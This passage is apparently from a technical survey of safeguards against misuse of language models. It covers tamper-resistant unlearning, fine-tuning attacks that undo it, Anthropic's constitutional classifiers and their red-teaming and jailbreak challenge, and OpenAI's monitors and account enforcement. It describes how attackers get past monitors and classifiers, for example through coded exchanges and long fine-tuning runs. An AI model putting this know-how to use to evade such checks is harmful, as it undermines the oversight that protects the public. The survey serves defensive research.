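Neither RMU nor circuit breakers prepares the model for an attacker who continues training it. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to do this with a method they called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, in this case one that scrambles its activations on hazardous text. It then repeats a cycle with an inner and an outer loop:

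1. In the inner loop, the program copies the model and plays the attacker, fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps to bring the dangerous knowledge back.
2. At several points along the way, it measures how well the attack is going.
3. In the outer loop, it changes the original weights, from before the attack, in the direction that would have made the attack go worse.
4. It also corrects the weights so that the model stays good at everything else, discards the attacked copy and starts again.

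Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such cycles. Writing θ for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the method looks for the θ that minimises:

- λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The average is over different simulated attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attack has failed, and L_retain is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations have not drifted. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would affect the weights 64 steps later would take too much computation, so the program treats the attacker's changes as a fixed addition to θ.

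Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L_TR that rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its guesses evenly over all possible next tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. The more obvious choice, maximizing the attacker's own error, taught models to make that error rise sharply during the first few steps of an attack, after which it fell and the attacker recovered.

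They tested the finished model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. General knowledge is the MMLU score, excluding the subjects closest to the restricted one.

| Subject | Safeguard | General knowledge | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
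| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but on average very little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by about 10.6 points, a large loss for a developer whose model competes with others. Giving less weight to tamper resistance reduced the loss in the biosecurity model to about 5 points, but raised its average score on the suppressed knowledge after attacks to 39.9%.

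TAR had other drawbacks. Every outer step of training requires a simulated attack, so even a model of 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, needed eight high-end GPUs. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that larger models would be difficult. Users could still fine-tune a TAR model on economics without reviving the hazardous knowledge, but when TAR defeated an attack, the model usually lost much of its general ability too. That loss is useful against an attacker, but it would also leave a biologist with a broken model if their training data happened to include some of the restricted material.

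TAR protected refusals much less effectively than it protected restrictions on knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, the model trained with TAR to refuse harmful requests still complied with 63.9% of them, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. It also had a lower conversation score, 6.3 compared with 8.1.

### What later tests found

A low WMDP score after unlearning could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but no longer produces it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish these cases. Suppose a model was trained to unlearn whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, nothing in the weights should depend on which year is correct.

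To check this, they made the model unlearn a large set of facts and then retrained it on four-fifths of them. The facts were independent, so learning the year of one event would not help the model predict the year of another. If the model then answered questions about the remaining fifth correctly, that information must still have been in its weights. For facts the model had learned in pre-training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

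This design avoids a problem with earlier tests, in which researchers retrained the model on the same facts they later asked it about and so could not tell whether it had remembered them or learned them again. Deeb and Roger also found that facts added by fine-tuning shortly before the test were easier to remove than facts learned in pre-training. Researchers who test unlearning on recently added facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pre-training, which is the kind that matters for misuse.

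TAR's weakness was that its protection depended on the details of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen signs of this when they left one kind of attack out of the simulations. That attack raised the biosecurity score to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when the simulations included it. The inner loop prepares the model for attacks its designers think of, but an attacker can choose a different one. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as a limit of adversarial training in general, because the strength of the simulated adversary limits how robust the finished model can be.

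Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR and a related method, RepNoise, and warned against relying on them too heavily. Ordinary changes to the fine-tuning set-up overturned the original conclusions, and even the random order of the training examples affected the results. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this for attacks of 1,000 steps and traced their earlier, more consistent results partly to a software library bug that kept reusing the same orders. They still found consistent protection against attacks of 500 steps. But an attacker can run 1,000 steps, or make several attempts and keep the one that works, so an average over attacks overstates the protection.

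*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also reports that even defences designed to resist tampering are easy to undo. *TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, found that current defences largely fail when the attacker tries a range of settings.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences for a common cause of failure. Some defences aim to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others aim to make it lose its general ability if it does. All 15 rely on limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights, which an attacker can ignore after release. The researchers applied six of the defences separately to each of four models, then ran an ordinary fine-tuning attack for longer than usual at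 three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

Some defences worked better than others. One kept harmfulness low throughout the attack on one of the four models, and in several runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so the attacker got a worse model. More often, the defence only delayed the attack. A developer can't solve this just by training the defence for longer, because that training has to stop at release, and the attacker can then continue for as long as they choose.

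By 2026 expectations were more modest. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough to deter people. They count thousands of open text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. They see more promise in filtering the pre-training data, which has given more durable results for broad scientific subjects.

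### Distilling or isolating the knowledge

Some researchers still pursued unlearning but no longer relied on light fine-tuning alone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested an idealised case, in which they trained a model that had learned the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. The trained model behaved like the one it imitated, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back because its weights still contained it.

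They then trained a student model with random weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. This technique is called distillation, and developers already use it widely to make small models from large ones. The student learned the abilities that its teacher displayed but not those it had suppressed, because the student started from nothing and could learn only from the outputs. Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team's practical method, UNDO, adds random noise to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model, damaging them without erasing them completely, and then trains the copy to imitate the undamaged version. This also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

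Other methods control where the model stores dangerous knowledge during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) lets the developer choose which weights each piece of training data can change. The developer can direct dangerous texts to one region of the network and delete that region after training. In the paper's experiments, the knowledge collected in the chosen region even when the researchers had labelled only some of the relevant data. This could be an advantage over filtering, where texts that the filter misses can still teach the model dangerous knowledge.

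*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a refined version, which divides the weights into a part to keep and a part to remove. Training on dangerous texts changes only the removable part. During training on ordinary texts, the program temporarily sets the removable part to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the removable part to zero permanently.

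*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Switching off a module gives a model much like one trained on filtered data. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though even the largest of these is far smaller than a leading model. A developer could train one model and decide which modules to switch on for each group of users.

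All these methods must be in place before pre-training begins, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents one for existing mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The method adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and then removes the new experts. Applying only the rule from *Beyond Data Filtering* left the model with a WMDP score of 68.4%, because that rule stops dangerous texts from adding to the original experts but doesn't remove the knowledge already in them. The full method did better but still needed a separate cleanup step for the remaining knowledge. Like RMU, that step acts on knowledge already spread through the network, so it is similarly uncertain whether a low score afterwards means the knowledge is gone.

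Even completely removing information from an open model might not prevent misuse, because anyone with the weights and suitable texts can try to teach the model that information again. As the title of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) indicates, a model can lack some information and still be easy to tamper with.

### What these methods add to a hosted model

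Most of these failures involve someone changing the weights, which users of a hosted model cannot do directly. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for hosted models and left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's interface, the developer can apply the unlearning again before deploying the altered model. For hosted models, it may be enough to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, provided that no prompt can bring it back.

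Handwritten jailbreaks against RMU showed that prompts can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge, so unlearning works better alongside other safeguards than as a replacement for them. It is a useful backup because it does not depend on recognising a harmful request. If a disguised question gets past the input classifier and the model's refusals, the model may still be unable to answer it. Circuit breakers provide a similar backup while the model is answering, and because they are built into the weights, they add no computation to each request. However, if a circuit breaker makes the model refuse too many harmless questions, the developer has to train the model again, whereas adjusting a classifier's threshold takes minutes.

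Hosting a model also makes it easier to manage the damage that unlearning does to its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues suggest giving the unlearned model to the general public and the original to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. A developer that releases open weights has to choose a single version for everyone, because if it also released the original, anyone could use that instead of the unlearned model.

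## Early 2025: classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) returned to checking the main model's inputs and outputs, instead of altering its weights as unlearning and circuit breakers do. The team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and wanted a safeguard strong enough for future models that might help a novice make a weapon.

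They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which they defined as strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. Such a jailbreak in effect removes the safeguards. A narrower one helps a novice less, because making a chemical weapon takes many steps and a novice usually cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the jailbreak works on two questions in ten, the novice is still stuck on the other eight.

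### From rules to training examples

OpenAI's moderation classifier of 2022 learned from real traffic that people had labelled. Very few users ask for help with chemical weapons, so the same approach would produce hardly any examples of the kind that matters most. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the examples instead:

1. Staff write a "constitution", which lists forbidden and permitted topics in plain language.
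2. A model trained to help with anything writes requests on all these topics, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The team multiplies the examples by having software translate and paraphrase them, change the system prompt and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The team adds a large pool of ordinary harmless exchanges, which came from contractors and not from customers' conversations.
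5. It fine-tunes two language models on the result, one to classify inputs and the other to classify outputs.

One constitution in the paper covers the most tightly controlled class of chemical weapons agents. It forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering them, and with evading the controls on their sale. Its permitted list includes school chemistry, common medicines and water purification. The list also includes forging identity cards and writing computer viruses, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons requests and other safeguards have to handle forgery and viruses.

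Examples from the permitted list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of it. Classifiers built from a raw pre-trained model also did better than those built from a finished assistant, which had already learned a broader idea of harm and might, for example, treat any discussion of explosives as forbidden.

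Written rules make it easy to change what the classifiers block. If a new danger appears, or the classifiers block too many harmless questions, staff can edit the lists, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. Llama Guard is more flexible still, because its rules can change without retraining. But a classifier trained on thousands of disguised requests is better prepared for them than one that only has instructions. Sharma and colleagues tested this by comparing their trained classifiers, built from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to act as a classifier, in one version with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run.

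### Stopping an answer partway

The input classifier reads everything the user has sent and gives a single verdict. The output classifier reads only the model's answer, so a user might try to evade it by getting an answer that looks meaningless without the question. The team therefore also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such coded exchanges. Judging answers in isolation remained a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the second-generation system of January 2026, addresses this by judging question and answer together.

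The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore see an answer as the model writes it, as they expect from a chatbot, and the system can stop a harmful answer before they have read all of it.

For an answer of T tokens, let sₜ be the estimate after token t, and let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Training minimises:

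- loss = λ × L_next + the sum of BCE(y, pₜ) over every t from 1 to T
- where pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from y. Because the loss adds up this penalty over every token, the classifier gets a lower loss by recognising a harmful answer early. L_next is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and λ sets the weight of this term.

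ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, the loss treats each estimate separately, which keeps training stable. Later it uses the highest estimate so far, which matches how the system works in use. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after each of the first four tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. The system stops the answer after the third token, and the fall to 0.4 doesn't change that.

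An output classifier could score well on complete answers but still stop a harmful one too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by cutting off 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the point where the system would have stopped them. In 117 of them (1.17%), the user would already have received harmful information.

### Red-teaming the prototype

The team first tested a prototype with human attackers. It advertised through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws, and invited 405 of the 800 people who applied. Of these, 183 actively took part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval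 of 3,242 to 7,417.

To grade participants' answers, the team collected answers to the same questions from a version of the model without safeguards and listed the details they usually contained. A language model then counted how many of these details each participant's answer included. An answer passed if it included at least half as many as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

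None of the 113 reports that participants submitted passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a fault in the serving system, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The best of the other reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so the counts may overstate how much useful help participants got.

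The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model without refusal training gave a passing answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other two safeguards.

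Sharma and colleagues used a simple calculation to estimate what this might mean for a real weapons project. They assumed that a novice with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the safeguards, the novice has a 60% chance of getting full detail, again with 95% success, and a 40% chance of getting partial detail, with 50% success. The chance of completing each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. For a project of 50 steps, the chance of completing them all falls from 7.7% to about 2 in a million. This assumes that the novice gets one attempt at each step and never asks again, so the reduction would be much smaller for someone persistent. The researchers acknowledge this and offer the calculation only as an illustration.

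A more basic problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refuses this often will stop many attacks, but nobody could have sold a product that used it.

### A usable version and its costs

The team then built an improved system to protect a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with smaller classifiers, more training data and a much longer list of permitted topics. This time it used automated tests. Anthropic's own paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The 86% figure is high partly because the team had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without refusal training. A subset of 5,681 prompts used techniques absent from the classifiers' training.

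On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They increased the cost of computation by an estimated 23.7%, nearly all of it from the input classifier, which must process the whole conversation again. In the sample used for the estimate, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600.

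The classifiers raised more false alarms for people who worked near the forbidden subject. They blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry. Larger classifiers also cost more, however, so this finding did little to help research chemists in 2025.

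### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one after another. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried, and the 339 who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge.

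Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It considered a second participant's jailbreak borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the approach for some questions. It said the other two did not meet its criteria. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

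Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) later estimated that each of the four had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 hours on average. Fifty hours is a little over a working week for a skilled person. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes a novice willing to spend more than two weeks, and whether that would be enough depends on how much slower a novice would be. A novice could also copy a jailbreak published by an expert, but some work would remain, since participants who had passed seven questions still needed at least three hours of active effort for the eighth.

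The challenge favoured attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week, though it could have done so with a commercial product. Anthropic adds that successful jailbreaks usually produced less complete answers than an unguarded model would. Its figures show this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 points to 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so the scores do not show how good their answers could have become.

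### Too expensive and too narrow?

Other researchers admired the scale of the tests but criticised the system's drawbacks. Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, had taken part in the red-teaming. He says in *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch, that the system often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. He was describing the prototype, and Anthropic replied that newer versions made fewer such mistakes. The article also notes that the system needs extra computation, which is a large recurring cost for a company that serves millions of people. Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales expects users to find ways of writing that the main model understands but the filter does not. This risk is greatest when the filter is a much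 smaller model than the one it protects.

Despite that expense, the classifiers cover few kinds of misuse. They don't cover fraud, blackmail or most cyberattacks, which affect far more people than attempts to make a chemical weapon.

Anthropic responds that only the gravest harms justify such a filter. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse of that kind. "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious," he said. Anthropic argues that a narrow target also makes jailbreaks rarer, because few people have a legitimate reason to look for one and those who do can apply for an exemption.

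The reply is convincing about false alarms, because each subject added to the classifiers would interrupt the work of another group of professionals. It is less convincing about computation, because the classifiers have to read every conversation however few topics are forbidden. A developer can reduce this computation by using the classifiers only on its most capable models, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

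### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 standard

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to release models with certain dangerous capabilities until it had adequate safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguard standard required for each. A model reaches the CBRN weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such a weapon. Anthropic must then meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard before releasing it. The policy is voluntary, and Perrigo points out that Anthropic can change it, judges its own compliance, and faces no outside penalty for breaking it.

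Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model had reached the threshold. The company said it could no longer rule this out and wanted to practise the protections before they became essential. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the older ASL-2 standard, which relies mainly on refusal training.

The deployment part of ASL-3 requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists seven criteria and the measures that the company took to meet them:

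| Criterion | What the developer has to show | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe | Consulted biosecurity experts |
| Defence in depth | Later safeguards can catch what earlier ones miss | Added classifiers, offline monitoring, a bug bounty and threat intelligence to refusal training |
| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Tested the classifiers during research and before release, and through the bounty |
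| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes jailbreaks promptly | Prepared to retrain the classifiers on new jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | It has decided in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and reviews that evidence | Used offline monitoring, the bounty and threat intelligence |
| Trusted users | Other controls make up for any safeguards it relaxes | Vetted these users and monitored them afterwards |
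| Third-party environments | The model meets the same criteria on a partner's servers | Used the same classifiers and access rules everywhere |

Offline monitoring examines conversations after they end, using larger classifiers that would be too slow to run during them. The bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Threat intelligence meant hiring outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords to exempted accounts. OpenAI also introduced monitors for dangerous biology in 2025. A later Anthropic risk report still lists classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and the bounty as safeguards for its ASL-3 models.

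ASL-3 covers CBRN weapons, but at first the new classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic was trying to prevent long, connected assistance with a weapon, where people could not get that assistance without a language model. It was not trying to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to keep users from learning single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, found a universal jailbreak for Opus 4 in a six-hour test, but it concerned chemical weapons, which the classifiers did not yet cover.

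### Anthropic's evidence that the safeguards sufficed

Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. It considered the most likely route to be a novice using a published universal jailbreak to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that someone could read the policy more strictly, as requiring obstacles on every route. It did not try to prove that the risk was below a particular number, because it thought nobody could measure the risk.

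The earlier human red-teaming was only indirect evidence about the classifiers Anthropic planned to release, since it had tested different ones. The new classifiers were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, both of which could make them weaker. Anthropic therefore ran automated tests on the new system. It blocked 99.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts built from 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier red-teaming, compared with 93.1% for the system tested in that red-teaming.

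The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions from WMDP, the test that Li and colleagues had used for unlearning. Anthropic presents this as evidence of broad coverage and says it did not expect 100% because the test leaves out the most sensitive questions. But this also means the classifiers blocked nearly two-thirds of a set that experts considered safe to publish, so rules with a narrow target can still affect a wide range of ordinary biology.

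To test rapid remediation, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming into an older and a newer half. It had a language model write many variations on the older prompts and retrained a classifier on them. Attacks from the newer half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%, but false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although deploying a new classifier could take days.

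Anthropic also tested whether one known jailbreak helped novices. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity experts graded the plans. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, between which Anthropic found no significant difference. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less. By the time of the release, the bounty had produced one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic patched after paying its finder $25,000, according to Perrigo.

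Anthropic concluded that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. Such limited access would badly disrupt someone who needs continual advice for months, but would matter much less to someone who can get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. Anthropic thinks the first case is far more likely, partly because experiments go wrong and novices need help to recover, but admits that this is not certain. The argument for releasing the model depends on this assumption about how people would make a weapon at least as much as on the classifiers' scores.

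It also depends on Anthropic keeping the weights, so ASL-3 has a second part on security. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for staff to notice. The standard does not cover states that specifically target the company, and Anthropic narrowed it further on 14 May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders. Anthropic notes that it may be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the red-teaming criterion if its developer publishes the weights or lets untrusted customers fine-tune it without checks.

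## 2025: monitoring accounts and tracing outputs

Anthropic's classifiers check one conversation at a time, but in arguing for the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assumed that a novice would need weeks or months of help to make a weapon. In that time, a developer can also look for users who repeatedly ask for such help. OpenAI relied on this kind of monitoring in its safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a model released in July 2025 that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could.

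### Two monitors and a record of each account

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) divides biological content into three main classes. Weaponisation means help that has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual use means practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying something that replicates itself, even if the purpose is a vaccine. Low-risk dual use means general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponisation requests and to give no detailed, usable help with high-risk dual use. It then added three checks that do not depend on the model's own refusals:

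1. A small, fast classifier decides whether an exchange concerns biology. Most traffic doesn't, so this keeps down the cost of the next check.
2. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, decides which class the content belongs to. The system blocks the answer if the class is dangerous.
3. Automated systems and biology specialists review suspicious accounts. OpenAI bans users who are trying to make a biological threat, tries to stop them from returning under other names and may report extreme cases to the police.

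The two monitors cover all of the agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools.

OpenAI tuned both monitors for recall, the share of the target content that a classifier catches. This lowered their precision, the share of flags that are correct. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. Its false positives do little damage because they only send harmless exchanges to the second monitor, but anything it misses never reaches that monitor.

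OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set of examples, including borderline questions and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. The monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. Ordinary questions are easier, so its recall is probably higher in ordinary use. Its precision there is harder to guess, because easier questions would raise it but dangerous ones are much rarer, which would lower it.

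The student whose virus was dying would probably have trouble with this system, because fixing her experiment counts as high-risk dual use. OpenAI accepted such drawbacks and planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted researchers detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weaponisation.

In August 2025 OpenAI used the same monitors for GPT-5, this time in a model that other companies could build into their own products. A company may serve thousands of people through a single account, so banning the account for one person's behaviour would cut off all the others. OpenAI introduced a "safety identifier", a label that these companies attach to each end user's requests, so that it can act against individuals. It can hold back answers to a flagged person until the monitor has checked the answers, or reject that person's requests permanently. A company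 that doesn't use the label after repeated harmful requests may lose access to the model.

### What outside testers found

Before each release, OpenAI let outside groups attack the safeguards. These groups included FAR AI, which had already tested Claude Opus 4; Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests; and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model | Testers | Effort | Result |
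|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 people with relevant PhDs | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| | FAR AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three attacks that beat some layers but not all |
| | UK AISI | Four rounds of attack and repair | Seven universal jailbreaks, which also worked on early versions of the agent |
| GPT-5 | 19 people with biology PhDs | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 of them with information useful for a weapon |
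| | FAR AI | 80 hours in one week | One possible route past the monitoring, with much worse answers |
| | Gray Swan's contestants | 28,367 attempts | 277 good reports, or 0.98% |
| | UK AISI | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model's refusals, one of which beat every layer |

Most of the successful attacks on GPT-5 got past the model's refusals but not the monitors. OpenAI examined 60 of the Gray Swan attacks and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading mistakes. It also says the monitor would have blocked the three useful answers the biologists obtained. But FAR AI warned that the agent's safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure.

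UK AISI's results were the most worrying, but its testers had far more help than a criminal would have. OpenAI gave them its internal policy on biological misuse, versions of the model without some guardrails, and the monitors' written reasoning, which showed them why an attack had failed. OpenAI says it patched the seven jailbreaks of the agent and was patching the one that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards.

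OpenAI adds that anyone developing that last jailbreak on the public service would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost the account. OpenAI had partly tested this prediction during the agent's red-teaming, when it sent two days of the testers' traffic to its enforcement team as though it came from ordinary users. The system queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned them. But red-teamers attack all day, and someone who sent a few requests a week or spread them over several accounts would be harder to notice.

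The system cards also report a trial in which novices answered long questions about making two biological agents, first with search engines and then with the AI agent as well. With the AI agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. The trial could detect only a large effect, so it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

### Which parts remained in late 2026

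OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two-stage design, now covering cyberattacks as well as biology and chemistry. The fast first stage now also uses classifiers that read the model's activations, and the second is still a reasoning model that compares the answer with a list of threats. OpenAI still runs a programme for patching new jailbreaks.

Account enforcement has changed more. In 2025 OpenAI mainly described banning people. It can now respond to a suspicious account in milder ways, such as watching it more closely, blocking more of its requests, or inviting the user to apply for trusted access. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal policy, which it can switch on for accounts that seem risky. Two people who ask the same question about a software flaw can therefore get different answers, depending on their accounts' earlier activity.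 OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" in subjects where defenders and attackers ask similar questions, and the milder responses reduce the harm when an account is flagged by mistake.

### Classifiers that read the policy

OpenAI calls the second-stage monitor in its own systems Safety Reasoner. In October 2025 it published the weights of a similar model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes. The user supplies a written policy and the text to check, and the model writes out its reasoning and a verdict. A conventional classifier instead has to infer the labellers' rule from thousands of labelled examples.

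Llama Guard could already take new categories in its input in 2023, but it did not reason about them before answering. OpenAI trained its model to work out how a policy applies to a case, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach when a danger is new or changing, when the distinctions are too subtle for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train one, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. For example, a gaming forum could write a rule about discussing cheats and start using it the same day.

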